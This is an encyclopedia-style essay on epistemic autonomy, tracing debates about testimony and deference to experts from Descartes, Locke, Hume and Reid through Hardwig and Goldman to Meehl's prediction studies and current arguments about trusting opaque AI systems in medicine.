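# Epistemic autonomy: thinking for oneself and trusting systems one cannot inspect

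## Believing on one's own reasoning and believing on trust

Epistemic autonomy means governing one's beliefs by one's own reasoning. The term comes from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. It applies to belief an idea long discussed in ethics and political philosophy, that of a person who decides the course of her own life. Philosophers came to epistemic autonomy late, and Matheson and Lougheed remark in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection of essays on the subject, that it has had little study compared with moral and political autonomy. Accounts of it differ over how much a person may rely on others and still count as thinking for herself. The question matters because people take most of what they believe about medicine, history and science from others, and many now take it from AI systems whose workings no user can examine.

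Suppose a patient wants to know whether she should take a certain drug to lower her risk of a stroke. She could read the clinical trials herself, ask a doctor who explains the reasons, ask a doctor who tells her to take it without explaining why, or ask an AI system. If she got the same correct answer each way, she would end up with the same true belief, but her grounds for it would depend on how she got the answer.

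The trials give her direct evidence, meaning facts or arguments that bear on the question itself. Suppose 30 in every 1,000 patients on a placebo had a stroke within five years, against 20 in every 1,000 on the drug. That difference is a fact about the drug, whatever anyone thinks of it. If she reads well, she also understands why the drug suits her, and can explain this and apply it to new cases. She might notice that the trials enrolled nobody over 75, and would then know to ask again at 76. This is also the hardest route. Cardiff University's *The Potential Pitfalls of Thinking for Yourself* points out that lay people who try to diagnose themselves can easily end up in a worse intellectual state than before, because weighing complex medical evidence takes a great deal of training.

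A patient whose doctor explains the reasoning to her still relies partly on testimony, which is anything one is told, in speech or writing, as a source of belief. She takes the doctor's word for the trial figures and her blood test results, but she draws the conclusion from them herself and would have some chance of noticing if the doctor had reasoned badly. Reading the trials also involves testimony, though less visibly, because she did not count the strokes herself and trusts the investigators to have reported them honestly.

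A patient who is given only a doctor's verdict has no reasoning to follow, so she defers. Deference is adopting a source's conclusion because the source holds it, not because one has followed its grounds. Her belief rests on track-record evidence, which shows that a source has usually been right and bears on the question only through the source. Such evidence can be very strong. A doctor who has advised similar patients for twenty years, and has seldom had to reverse her advice, is probably right this time too. The patient may well have a better chance of a true belief by trusting her than by puzzling over statistics she only half follows. But if the patient starts a second medicine next month, she cannot tell whether the advice still stands. And if she learns that the drug's maker pays the doctor for each prescription, her whole case for taking it weakens at once. That news is a defeater,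 information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief or for trust in a source. A patient who had read the trials could disregard it, unless the maker also ran the trials.

The AI system's answer resembles both doctors'. It usually comes with fluently written reasons, and where she can follow and check them, it helps her much as the explaining doctor does. Where she cannot, she is deferring to a source that is epistemically opaque, meaning that its user does not, or cannot, know the relevant steps of its process. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems have proved reliable enough to count as artificial epistemic authorities, systems better placed than their users to answer questions in some domain. He also thinks that the familiar dangers of deference are greater with these systems, partly because they are opaque and partly because they give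 few signs when they fail.

Philosophers disagree about how much someone who defers to a source, such as a patient, needs to know about that source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. For example, a hearer can believe a friend who says she has a new puppy because, on earlier occasions, the hearer could go and see the puppy for herself. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people tell her as long as she has no undefeated defeater. They object that if positive reasons were required, a three-year-old could not justifiably believe her parents, and a traveller could not justifiably believe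 a stranger who gives directions to the hotel. Reductionists object that without this requirement, a reader may believe an anonymous blogger merely because she has no reason to doubt him.

The patient has many reasons to believe the doctor, though a strict reductionist would object that the licence on the wall and the clinic's good name are only more testimony. The dispute matters more with the AI system. Reid argues for believing people by default because they are by nature disposed to tell the truth and have some sense of when others are not to be trusted. Neither point obviously applies to exchanges with a machine. So even someone who thinks strangers deserve belief by default has grounds to look for a track record before believing an AI system.

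### Self-reliance and self-government

Epistemic autonomy can be read strictly, as self-reliance, or more loosely, as self-government. A self-reliant person accepts only what she has found out or checked for herself. The purest case is the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's autonomous knower, who takes nobody's word for anything. A self-governing person decides for herself, with good reason, when and whom to trust. Cardiff University's *Socializing Intellectual Autonomy* (2020) describes the same two ideas and warns that thinking in these terms can make autonomy look like withdrawal from one's community.

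The two readings differ on the patient who accepts her doctor's verdict without an explanation. By the standard of self-reliance, she has given up her autonomy on this question, however good the doctor is. Matheson and Lougheed quote a definition by Sanford Goldberg, on which the autonomous subject has the reasons in her own possession, appreciates their significance, and could say, if asked, how they bear on her judgement. If asked why the drug is right for her, this patient can only name her doctor. The patient whose doctor explained comes much closer to meeting Goldberg's definition. She still falls short of Fricker's knower because she took the figures on trust, and strictly speaking, the patient who read the trials also falls short.

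Accepting the doctor's bare verdict may be consistent with self-government. Thomas Scanlon wrote in 1972 that an autonomous person may rely on the judgement of others, provided she is prepared to give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and to weigh it against contrary evidence. Nathan King, another philosopher whom Matheson and Lougheed cite, describes this as "thinking for ourselves, not by ourselves". A patient who knows nothing about the drug can meet Scanlon's condition if she chose her doctor for the doctor's experience with strokes and would seek a second opinion if the leaflet in the packet contradicted the advice.

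Philosophers who accept this much still disagree about how good the patient's judgement must be. Tanesini, in *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices*, ties autonomy to answerability, the capacity to evaluate reasons for and against one's belief. On her account, someone who believes a thing merely because another person said so can be autonomous if they are able to consider reasons for withholding trust. An indoctrinated follower of a guru is not autonomous, even if he can recite arguments for the doctrine, because he cannot entertain the thought that the guru might be wrong. Tanesini accepts that answerable people can still judge badly, so a patient who carelessly trusts a quack counts as autonomous and deserves the blame for it.

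Matheson sets a higher standard in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*. He treats epistemic autonomy as a virtue, a settled disposition to judge well when to rely on one's own thinking and when on other people's, and he holds that doing one's best is not enough. He places the virtue between two unhealthy characters: the Maverick, who refuses to take anyone's word for anything, and the Codependent, who defers even about whom to defer to. The quack's patient lacks this virtue even if she tried hard to choose well. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Tanesini asks whose belief it is, while Matheson asks whether its owner manages her beliefs well.

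Self-government is the more usable standard, because none of the patient's four routes meets the standard of pure self-reliance. But it makes much depend on her reasons for trust. Her reasons for trusting the doctor are easy to list. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) bases the legitimacy of a patient's trust on the clinician's training, experience and knowledge. She may have little reason to trust the AI system beyond a run of earlier answers that sounded right, on matters she also could not check. If its mistakes also read just like its correct answers, she has very little evidence on which to exercise the capacity that Tanesini asks for.

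### Three kinds of source that a user cannot inspect

People call many things black boxes, but these differ in ways that matter for trust. Some are opaque because the user lacks the training to follow them. The patient may be unable to follow the statistical analysis behind the stroke trials, even if a statistician would find it routine. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro stresses that opacity, on the standard definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is always relative to a knower, and argues that it comes in degrees. The patient could take a course to understand the analysis better or, more realistically, ask somebody qualified to go over it for her.

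In other cases the owner keeps the workings secret. A hospital might rank patients by a risk score whose maker treats the formula as a trade secret. The formula could be simple enough for a schoolchild to apply, but no amount of training would help someone check it without seeing it. A regulator who obtained the formula could check every step. Secrecy also gives people reason to suspect that the owner is hiding where the formula fails.

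Some processes are impossible for anyone to follow, even with extensive training and full documentation. Consulting an expert doesn't help the patient here, because the expert is in nearly the same position as she is, and the owner has nothing more to disclose. People can still test such a process by comparing its outputs with what turns out to be true, and they can sometimes make parts of it clearer, but otherwise they have to rely on its track record.

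A large neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is among the processes that nobody can follow, even when its owner publishes all its weights. The weights are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the units in the next layer. A training procedure sets them, rather than engineers, by starting with random values and repeatedly making small adjustments that reduce the errors in the network's outputs on a vast body of examples. When the patient types her question, a computer turns her words into lists of numbers, combines these with the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. It picks one and repeats the calculation for the next fragment. Anybody with the weights and a big enough machine can rerun all this. But reading a hundred billion weights at one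 a second would take a person about 3,200 years, and the reader would find no statement that the drug is bad for the kidneys. Such information is generally spread across many weights, which also serve unrelated purposes. Researchers can identify some patterns in a network that match recognisable concepts, and can trace parts of the path from a question to an answer. Nobody can yet set out the whole path as a chain of reasons for another person to check.

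Many commercial AI systems are secret as well as impossible to follow, and people easily confuse the two problems. Publishing a system's weights is valuable because it lets outsiders run their own tests and look for hidden faults, but it does not give the patient or her doctor the grounds for the answer about the drug.

A doctor's brain is as closed to inspection as an AI system, but her grounds (a trial, a guideline, a blood test) mostly lie outside her head, and a second doctor can examine them and disagree. The two are more alike when a veteran clinician senses that something is wrong and cannot say what. Her hunch resembles a network's output, and other people have much the same reason to believe it, which is that she has been right before. Conversely, if an AI system cites a real trial, the patient can look it up, and to that extent the system's inner workings stop mattering to her.

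### Three questions about trust

If autonomy means self-reliance, relying on others reduces it by definition. Those who instead see autonomy as self-government reply that a patient's reason to trust her doctor is as much her own as a reason to trust her own reading of the clinical trials. Even if they are right, the patient who relies on her doctor may lack understanding. Matheson holds that understanding requires possessing the direct evidence and seeing for oneself how it supports the conclusion, which trust cannot provide, however well placed.

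A good record may not be reason enough to believe a system. If an AI system has answered 95 of 100 questions about drugs correctly, a patient seems to have a strong reason to accept its next answer, and patients accept doctors' answers on weaker evidence. But the hundred questions concerned other patients. If she has an unusual condition, the record may be little help in judging the answer to her question, and without access to the system's steps, it is hard for her to tell whether it does well in cases like hers.

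The last question is whether AI systems differ in kind from earlier aids. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* notes that people do not usually treat calculators, maps or clocks as epistemic authorities in the way they treat a clinician. Hauswald (2025), as reported in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), argues that AI can be an authority in a functional sense, because the gap in knowledge, the opacity and the deference resemble those between lay people and human experts. The contrary view is that a patient who consulted a book or a page of search results still had to judge for herself, whereas an AI system gives her a judgement already made.

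## Self-reliance as an ideal and the case against it, 1641 to 2006

### Descartes, Locke and Kant

The best-known statement of self-reliance is René Descartes's *Meditations* (1641). Descartes had accepted many falsehoods since childhood and built other beliefs on them, so he resolved to start again and withhold assent from anything he could find a reason to doubt. His senses had sometimes deceived him, he might be dreaming, and a powerful demon might be misleading him even about arithmetic. But he could not doubt that he existed, because he had to exist to doubt. He then argued that God exists and would not deceive him, so he could accept whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly. He takes nobody's word at any step, for a reason he had given in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished work of about 1628. Someone who memorised every proof that others had found would still not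 be a mathematician if he could not solve problems himself, and someone who had read all of Plato and Aristotle but could not judge a question would have learned history rather than science.

Descartes meant his doubt as a method of inquiry, not as a guide to everyday life. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he decided to follow the laws and customs of his country, and the most moderate opinions of sensible people, for as long as his doubts lasted. He could have taken a drug on a doctor's word, though he would have denied knowing that it was the right one.

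John Locke made a similar denial part of his theory of knowledge. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) he wrote that other men's opinions floating in our brains make us "not one jot the more knowing", even if they happen to be true. This follows from his definition of knowledge as perceiving for oneself how ideas agree or disagree. A patient who hears only her doctor's verdict does not perceive this, so she has an opinion where the doctor may have knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke and Plato both thought testimony inferior because the hearer does not check it for herself. But Locke told people to weigh testimony, believing it more or less firmly according to the number of witnesses, their honesty and skill, their purposes, and whether anybody contradicted them.

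The motto "Have the courage to use your own understanding" comes from Immanuel Kant's essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). Kant calls people immature if they cannot use their understanding without someone else's guidance, and he blames them for it if they lack courage rather than intelligence. His examples are people who use a book in place of their own understanding, rely on a pastor in place of their conscience, and let a doctor decide their diet.

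Kant forbade less than the motto suggests. He thought that an officer must carry out his orders and a clergyman must teach his church's doctrine, as long as both are free to criticise the orders and the doctrine in print. He also accepted that people can rely on reports. In an essay of 1786 he wrote that someone who has never been to Rome can say he knows, rather than merely believes, that the city exists. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790) he paired the maxim of thinking for oneself with that of thinking from the standpoint of everyone else. In these passages he is closer to self-government than to strict self-reliance. His remark about the doctor fits this reading only if he had in mind people who could judge their own diet but cannot be bothered. Matheson and Lougheed mention a proposal by Joseph Shieber (2010) to limit Kant's advice to philosophy, morals and mathematics, where a person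 can often work out the answer by reflection.

### Hume and Reid on believing what people say

In the chapter on miracles in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that nothing in the nature of a report guarantees its truth. He thought that people believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and that they should believe a report only as firmly as that experience warrants. A report loses weight if the witnesses are few, contradict each other, have a doubtful character or stand to gain. A reported miracle also contradicts all ordinary experience, so Hume would accept one only if it would be a greater miracle for the testimony to be false.

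On Hume's account, people have the same sort of reason to believe a traveller as to believe a barometer, which is that such reports or readings have usually turned out right. The hearer need not understand the traveller's grounds, just as she need not know how a barometer works. So Hume, one of the great opponents of credulity, already allows people to rely on sources they cannot inspect, provided that sources of that kind have a good track record.

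The record may be too thin, though. Locke tells of a king of Siam who believed a Dutch ambassador's strange stories until the ambassador said that in Holland the water sometimes grew so hard in winter that it would bear an elephant. The king decided that the ambassador was lying, and he had reasoned soundly from all the experience he had. C. A. J. Coady's book *Testimony* (1992) raises the deeper objection that "experience" here could mean either one hearer's experience or mankind's. A single hearer has checked far too few reports for herself to conclude that testimony is generally reliable. Mankind's experience is large enough, but she knows about it only from testimony.

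Thomas Reid argued in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that trust in others is part of human nature, as reliance on the senses is. He pointed out that small children believe everything they are told and learn to be careful by being deceived. If people learned from experience to believe others, children would start out the most sceptical and grow more trusting with age. Fricker, in *Against Gullibility*, attacks the modern version of this view, in which non-reductionists claim a presumptive right to believe what others say.

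Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is not convinced that we must reject Hume's side of the dispute. A small child mostly hears people talk about things in plain view, such as a cat or a toy under the piano, and can see that the speaker is looking at them too. She might therefore gather good evidence quite early that people usually know what they are talking about. Goldman makes this suggestion tentatively, and he thinks the dispute can stay open because a default right to believe what others say settles so little in practice. If a stranger in the street states an advanced theorem, it matters whether he is a professor of mathematics or a nine-year-old. A driver resting with her eyes shut may believe a voice that names the make and colour of each passing car, but not after she looks up and finds the speaker blindfolded. If two people contradict each other, a listener cannot be entitled to believe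 both.

### Hardwig's argument for dependence

Hume and Reid were thinking mainly of ordinary witnesses, who report what almost anyone in their place could have seen. Experts, however, report the results of inquiries that most of their listeners could never carry out. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued from this that self-reliance is often irrational as well as impractical.

Hardwig's argument begins with two people, A and B. A has evidence for a claim, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. B has none, but he has good reasons to believe that A has done the necessary research. Hardwig holds that B then has good reason to believe the claim himself, even if he could not do the research or judge A's evidence, and might not even understand it. Anyone who denies this would have to say that most beliefs in any complex culture are irrational, and that people become less rational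 as their culture learns more, which Hardwig thinks is absurd.

Hardwig adds that B's reason is not evidence for the claim. The case against smoking gets no stronger when B hears that A has studied it, and a chain of people who cite one another proves nothing unless somebody at the end has the evidence. This is right about the case scientists could present to the public. It is less convincing about B, who should be more confident after hearing about A's study, and Goldman's analysis treats an expert's belief as evidence. Hardwig grants that the disagreement is partly about the word "evidence". His argument requires only that B's reasons depend on A's, which is hard to deny.

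Hardwig then argues, more radically, that it is sometimes more rational to defer to experts than to think for oneself. A conscientious layman may feel that he should read up on the subject and make up his own mind. Hardwig traces this feeling to the ideal behind Kant's "think for oneself" (he quotes this maxim without its companion about other people's standpoints) and calls the ideal romantic. A talented person could escape dependence on any given expert, but someone who tried to escape it everywhere would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A layman can check one expert by asking others, but then he depends on them too. He can raise an objection, but only people with the right training can tell whether it is good. If they reject it, Hardwig says, he may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good to him.

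According to Hardwig, a layman may refuse to defer to an expert if he has grounds to think the expert is biased, lying or giving in to pressure from colleagues. Where experts are divided, he should suspend belief, and if he cannot wait, he will have to choose on grounds that are not rational. Even in ordinary cases, Hardwig's argument assumes that the layman has good reasons to think the expert knows the subject, yet Hardwig admits that a layman can spot only the more obvious quacks.

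### Whose knowledge is it?

Experts depend on other experts in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. The team fired high-energy photons into a bubble chamber at Stanford to measure how often this produced short-lived particles called charmed particles. William Bugg, one of the authors, described the work to Hardwig. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that showed charm. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes in theory that the results might call for, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Even someone able to do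 all of it alone would have finished long after the result was obsolete.

Hardwig asks who knows such a result, using a simplified case with five people. A knows one fact and B knows another. C takes A's fact on trust and draws a conclusion from it. D accepts C's conclusion and B's fact, and infers the final result from them. E hears the result from D. Nobody in the chain has all the evidence. Hardwig sees two ways to describe this. Either D and E know the result "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it, and its members may say "we know" but not "I know".

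Although no single person could defend every step in Hardwig's chain, the reasons still belong to people. A can defend the first fact and C can defend the inference from it, so anyone with doubts could take each one to the person responsible for that step.

The group answer preserves Locke's rule that a knower must have the evidence, but Hardwig counts E as part of the community that knows the result, even though E did none of the work and only heard the result. If being told is enough to make someone a member, "we know" means little more than that E knows vicariously. The answer also fits badly with how scientists use results. A physicist in another country who puts the measured value into her own calculation relies on it as an individual, and her colleagues will blame her, not the community, if she had reason to distrust it. And even if a group knows something, its members can still come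 to know it by relying on the group. Group knowledge does explain why a reader should care how the team worked. According to Bugg, a few people drafted the article, and the team then met to argue about the methods of analysis. Those arguments help make the result credible. But vicarious knowledge seems the better description of what E has, and if so, Locke's rule fails for scientists as well as for patients.

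### Goldman's novice and two experts

Hardwig leaves open how a layman could have good reasons to trust one expert over another, and Goldman takes up that question. He considers a novice who has to choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other, without becoming an expert herself. Suppose one specialist tells the patient from the previous section to take the drug against strokes and another tells her not to. Goldman goes through five kinds of evidence she might use, several of which are already on Locke's list.

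She could listen to the arguments. Many of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true, and she will also struggle to judge how well they support the conclusion. But she may notice that one specialist answers every objection while the other leaves his rival's points unanswered, and infer that the first probably knows more. This inference is delicate because a quick and smooth reply may come from practice in debate rather than mastery of the subject.

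She could also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman uses probability theory to work out when numbers ought to matter. Let H be the claim that the drug suits her, X the fact that one doctor believes H, and Y the fact that a second doctor believes it too. The two beliefs together should multiply her odds on H by

[P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H)] / [P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X and not-H)]

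where P(X | H) is the probability that the first doctor believes H if H is true. Suppose that she starts at even odds, and that each doctor would endorse the drug with probability 0.8 if it suits her and 0.2 if it does not. The first endorsement multiplies her odds by four, which makes H 80 per cent likely. A second doctor who judges independently multiplies them by four again, for about 94 per cent. But if the second doctor repeats whatever the first one says, the two terms for Y are both 1 and cancel out, and she should stay at 80 per cent. The same happens with a doctor who copies the first only some of the time, so long as he is just as likely to do it when the first is wrong.

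Another person's agreement therefore counts as further evidence only if he might have caught the mistake, for instance because he ran his own experiment or examined the first doctor's reasons critically. A thousand disciples who believe whatever their guru says add no evidence to his word. Goldman thinks that a novice may well be right to side with a near-unanimous field, but that such agreement is rare. When experts are more evenly split, the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent, and the novice usually can't tell whether it is.

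Credentials and the ratings of other experts have much the same weakness. The people who award a degree certify that the candidate has mastered the methods and accepted the facts that they consider basic, so a diploma is another form of agreement. If the whole field is mistaken, its diplomas are little evidence of expertise. Goldman mentions a critique of the mental health professions by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found their expertise very doubtful despite their credentials.

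Evidence of bias is easier for a novice to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with nonprofit funding, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. If the patient learns that the maker pays only one of her two specialists, she has a good reason to prefer the other. But often both have something to gain. Worse, everyone in a discipline may share a bias, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, and then she has no unbiased expert to compare them with.

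Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that a novice who cannot judge a specialist's field can still learn how often the specialist has been right, because a question can be esoteric at one time and open to everybody later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there will be able to see the answer on the day. Similarly, a car owner who could never have named the fault can see that the car runs again. A person who keeps giving right answers of this kind, when there were thousands of wrong ones to choose from, is not guessing. Once a novice has identified a few experts this way, she can extend some trust to the people they have trained or recommend.

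Goldman concedes that novices seldom have such records, and that a juror cannot collect them during a trial. An answer's success can also be hard to see. If the patient takes the drug and has no stroke for five years, she has learned almost nothing about her specialist, because 970 in every 1,000 patients on the placebo had no stroke either. She would need a clinical trial comparing large numbers of treated and untreated patients, and she would have to take somebody's word for its results.

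Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees with him that novices should not try to settle such questions themselves, because training gives experts such a large advantage. But it proposes giving up his problem altogether, which is hard advice to follow for a patient who has to decide this week.

### The autonomous knower and the epistemic egoist

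Someone who decided it was safest to trust nobody would know very little, as Elizabeth Fricker's 2006 portrait of the autonomous knower shows. She would not know when or where she was born, or anything that happened before her birth. She would know no geography beyond the places she had visited, and hardly any science, since even using a thermometer means trusting whoever marked its scale. Fricker accepts that a being with far greater powers might live like this, but a human being who tried would be, in a phrase that Matheson and Lougheed quote, "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent".

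The charge of incoherence is the most interesting of the three because it arises from self-reliance itself. The autonomous knower will have noticed that people who witnessed an event usually know what happened, and that her neighbour can tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. If she reasons well from these observations, she will conclude that others are sometimes better placed to know than she is. She then has to ignore her own evidence to keep refusing their word.

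Fricker's argument still leaves room for an individualist who trusts others only when her own evidence supports it, much as Hume advised. Zagzebski (2007), in *Ethical and epistemic egoism and the ideal of autonomy*, criticizes this position too. She distinguishes three degrees of epistemic egoism, each modelled on a form of ethical egoism, and argues that all three are incoherent. The most extreme egoist never believes anything on testimony. Milder egoists do, but they don't trust other people's faculties in the way they trust their own.

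Zagzebski argues that the egoist cannot prove that her senses and memory are reliable without using them, so she has to begin by trusting them without proof. *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth* (2013) traces this trust to a natural desire for truth, and a belief that the desire can be satisfied, without which nobody could lead a normal life. Other people have the same desire and the same sort of faculties, so if these are good enough grounds for the egoist's basic trust in herself, consistency requires her to extend the same basic trust to them. If she refuses all trust in others, she undermines her trust in herself, because she is treating the grounds for it as inadequate.

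The egoist can answer that the two cases are not quite alike, since she has to use her own faculties even when she decides whether to trust someone else's. Goldman raises a related doubt about the philosopher Richard Foley, who also derives trust in others from self-trust and from their similarity to oneself. Foley says that in a conflict a person has more reason to trust herself, and Goldman asks why, if trust in others is really fundamental. The blog post *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms* defends the asymmetry by arguing that, at the most basic level, what a person should believe depends on her own standpoint in a way it doesn't depend on anyone else's. But the post also says that in practice people should mostly behave as if there were no such difference, so it gives extreme egoism little support.

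Zagzebski's argument, if it works, supports a basic trust in human faculties in general. It does not help the patient decide which of two specialists to believe, because both have the faculties and the desire for truth that earn such trust. In a 2012 book, Zagzebski went on to argue that conscientious self-government itself requires believing on authority.

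## Trusting predictions on their track record, 1954 to 2026

### Meehl's comparison of clinicians and formulas

Goldman thought that a track record might be a novice's best evidence about an expert, but that novices could seldom get one. Researchers had been collecting such records since the parole studies of the 1920s. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting how people would turn out, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In one, a clinician or other professional studied the case and formed an opinion. In the other, a statistical formula combined a few recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions, using weights worked out from past cases. The professionals were not clearly better in any of the studies.

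In one of them, an equation and a hospital's psychiatrists both predicted how patients would respond to shock therapy. The equation did much better, even though it used vague impressions of the kind the psychiatrists relied on. The comparison was probably biased in the psychiatrists' favor, because the hospital's staff met afterwards to judge how well each patient had done.

Larger reviews had much the same results. In 1996, William Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies. Formulas clearly beat people in 64 of them, people clearly beat formulas in 8, and the other 64 were close. Grove's full analysis, published with colleagues in 2000, put the average advantage of formulas at about 10 per cent. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's summary that "not more than 5 percent" of the studies went the other way, though 8 in 136 is nearer 6 per cent.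 The usual result was therefore a tie or a modest win for the formula. Even a tie was embarrassing for professionals, because they had training and could give reasons for their predictions, while the formula had only its track record.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, attributes the result to how these contests are set up. They have only a few possible outcomes, use data a machine can read, and score each side by how often it is right on average. Suppose 70 in every 100 past prisoners with a certain age and record kept their parole. A formula that predicts success for all such prisoners will be right about 70 per cent of the time. A parole board that tries to pick out the failures can beat the formula only if more than half of the people it picks do fail. If it picked 30 of the 100 at random, about 21 of them would have succeeded, and its score would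 drop to about 58 per cent.

The exact weights matter little. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that even a formula that weights every factor equally beats clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome from numerical data.

Meehl accepted that a clinician may know something that the formula leaves out. If a formula gives a man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But people who are free to overrule a formula tend to see such exceptions too often, which makes their predictions less accurate overall. Philosophers later used similar reasoning to argue that an authority's verdict should replace a layman's own reasons.

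Doctors who examine the patient in front of them may do better than Meehl's clinicians. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosis were rarely superior to doctors' judgement. Generally, whichever of the two missed fewer cases also told fewer healthy people that they were well. The review covered few studies, so it hardly overturns Meehl's result, but it suggests that a formula needs a good record at the specific task, even if formulas have generally done well elsewhere.

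### Is a good record enough?

A clinician who distrusted one of Meehl's formulas could read it and object to a weight, but nobody can do that with a neural network, so the case for believing it has to depend much more on its record. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that this should be familiar in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know why lithium steadies mood. Experienced doctors also adjust treatments on hunches they cannot explain.

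London also thinks plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was false. Researchers expected beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but had to stop a trial early because those who took them were more likely to get cancer and to die. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although someone had a theory of why each should work. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing deserves more trust than a good explanation, and that always preferring simpler but less accurate models would lead to more deaths.

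London's comparison with aspirin sets a high standard for AI. Doctors learned to trust aspirin from what happened to people who took it, whereas a network may only have scored well on stored images. London accepts this and would limit each system to the task it was tested on. He also wants trials comparing it with ordinary care before hospitals adopt it.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) offer a theory of why someone could be justified in believing such a system. They start from reliabilism, Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A person can be justified in believing what she sees without knowing how eyes work. Goldman later compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine, which will probably make a good cup tomorrow as well as today, unlike a bad machine that got lucky once. Durán and Formanek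 apply reliabilism to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. They hold that researchers can be justified in believing a reliable simulation's results even though no one could check all its steps.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for telling a reliable program from a lucky one. First, developers can verify that the program correctly carries out the mathematics it is based on, and validate its results against measurements. Second, they can test for robustness by checking whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy put its peak at nearly the same time, though one had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population falling ill. The third source is the past successes and failures of the techniques used, and the fourth is expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself.

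Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require researchers to have reasons for thinking these sources of evidence are reliable. This is sensible, since a validation shows little if the measurements were bad. But those reasons need further reasons to support them, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends. Hume faced a similar difficulty when he tried to base all trust in testimony on experience.

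Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend computational reliabilism to medicine. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that hospital staff can justifiably believe its answers if it is reliable. They do not think a second program that explains the first would solve the problem, because staff would then have to trust the second one. They still propose adding transparency to the list of indicators and at one point call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the theory does not require it.

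Even a reliable prediction can leave open how to act on it. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both can accept the prediction, and both are putting safety first. So a patient who defers to a program about her risks may still have to decide for herself what to do about them.

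Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, goes further and denies that reliability is merely a matter of track record. His example is a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It ranked a randomly chosen criminal's photograph above a randomly chosen non-criminal's 95.4 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained it, the network did no better than guessing, which suggests that it had originally found a real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán still holds that nobody should believe its classification of a suspect, because what counts as a crime depends on law and social circumstances, and the network's design used nothing that psychologists and lawyers know about the subject.

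Durán is right about the network, but his reason changes the theory. If users must know enough about crime to see that a face is the wrong basis for predicting it, they are relying partly on direct evidence about the subject and not only on the track record.

### The case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people don't usually have to choose between accuracy and a model they can follow. She says simple models tend to predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful facts about each case. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Being able to read the results helped more, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

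Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that a computer found in records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS.

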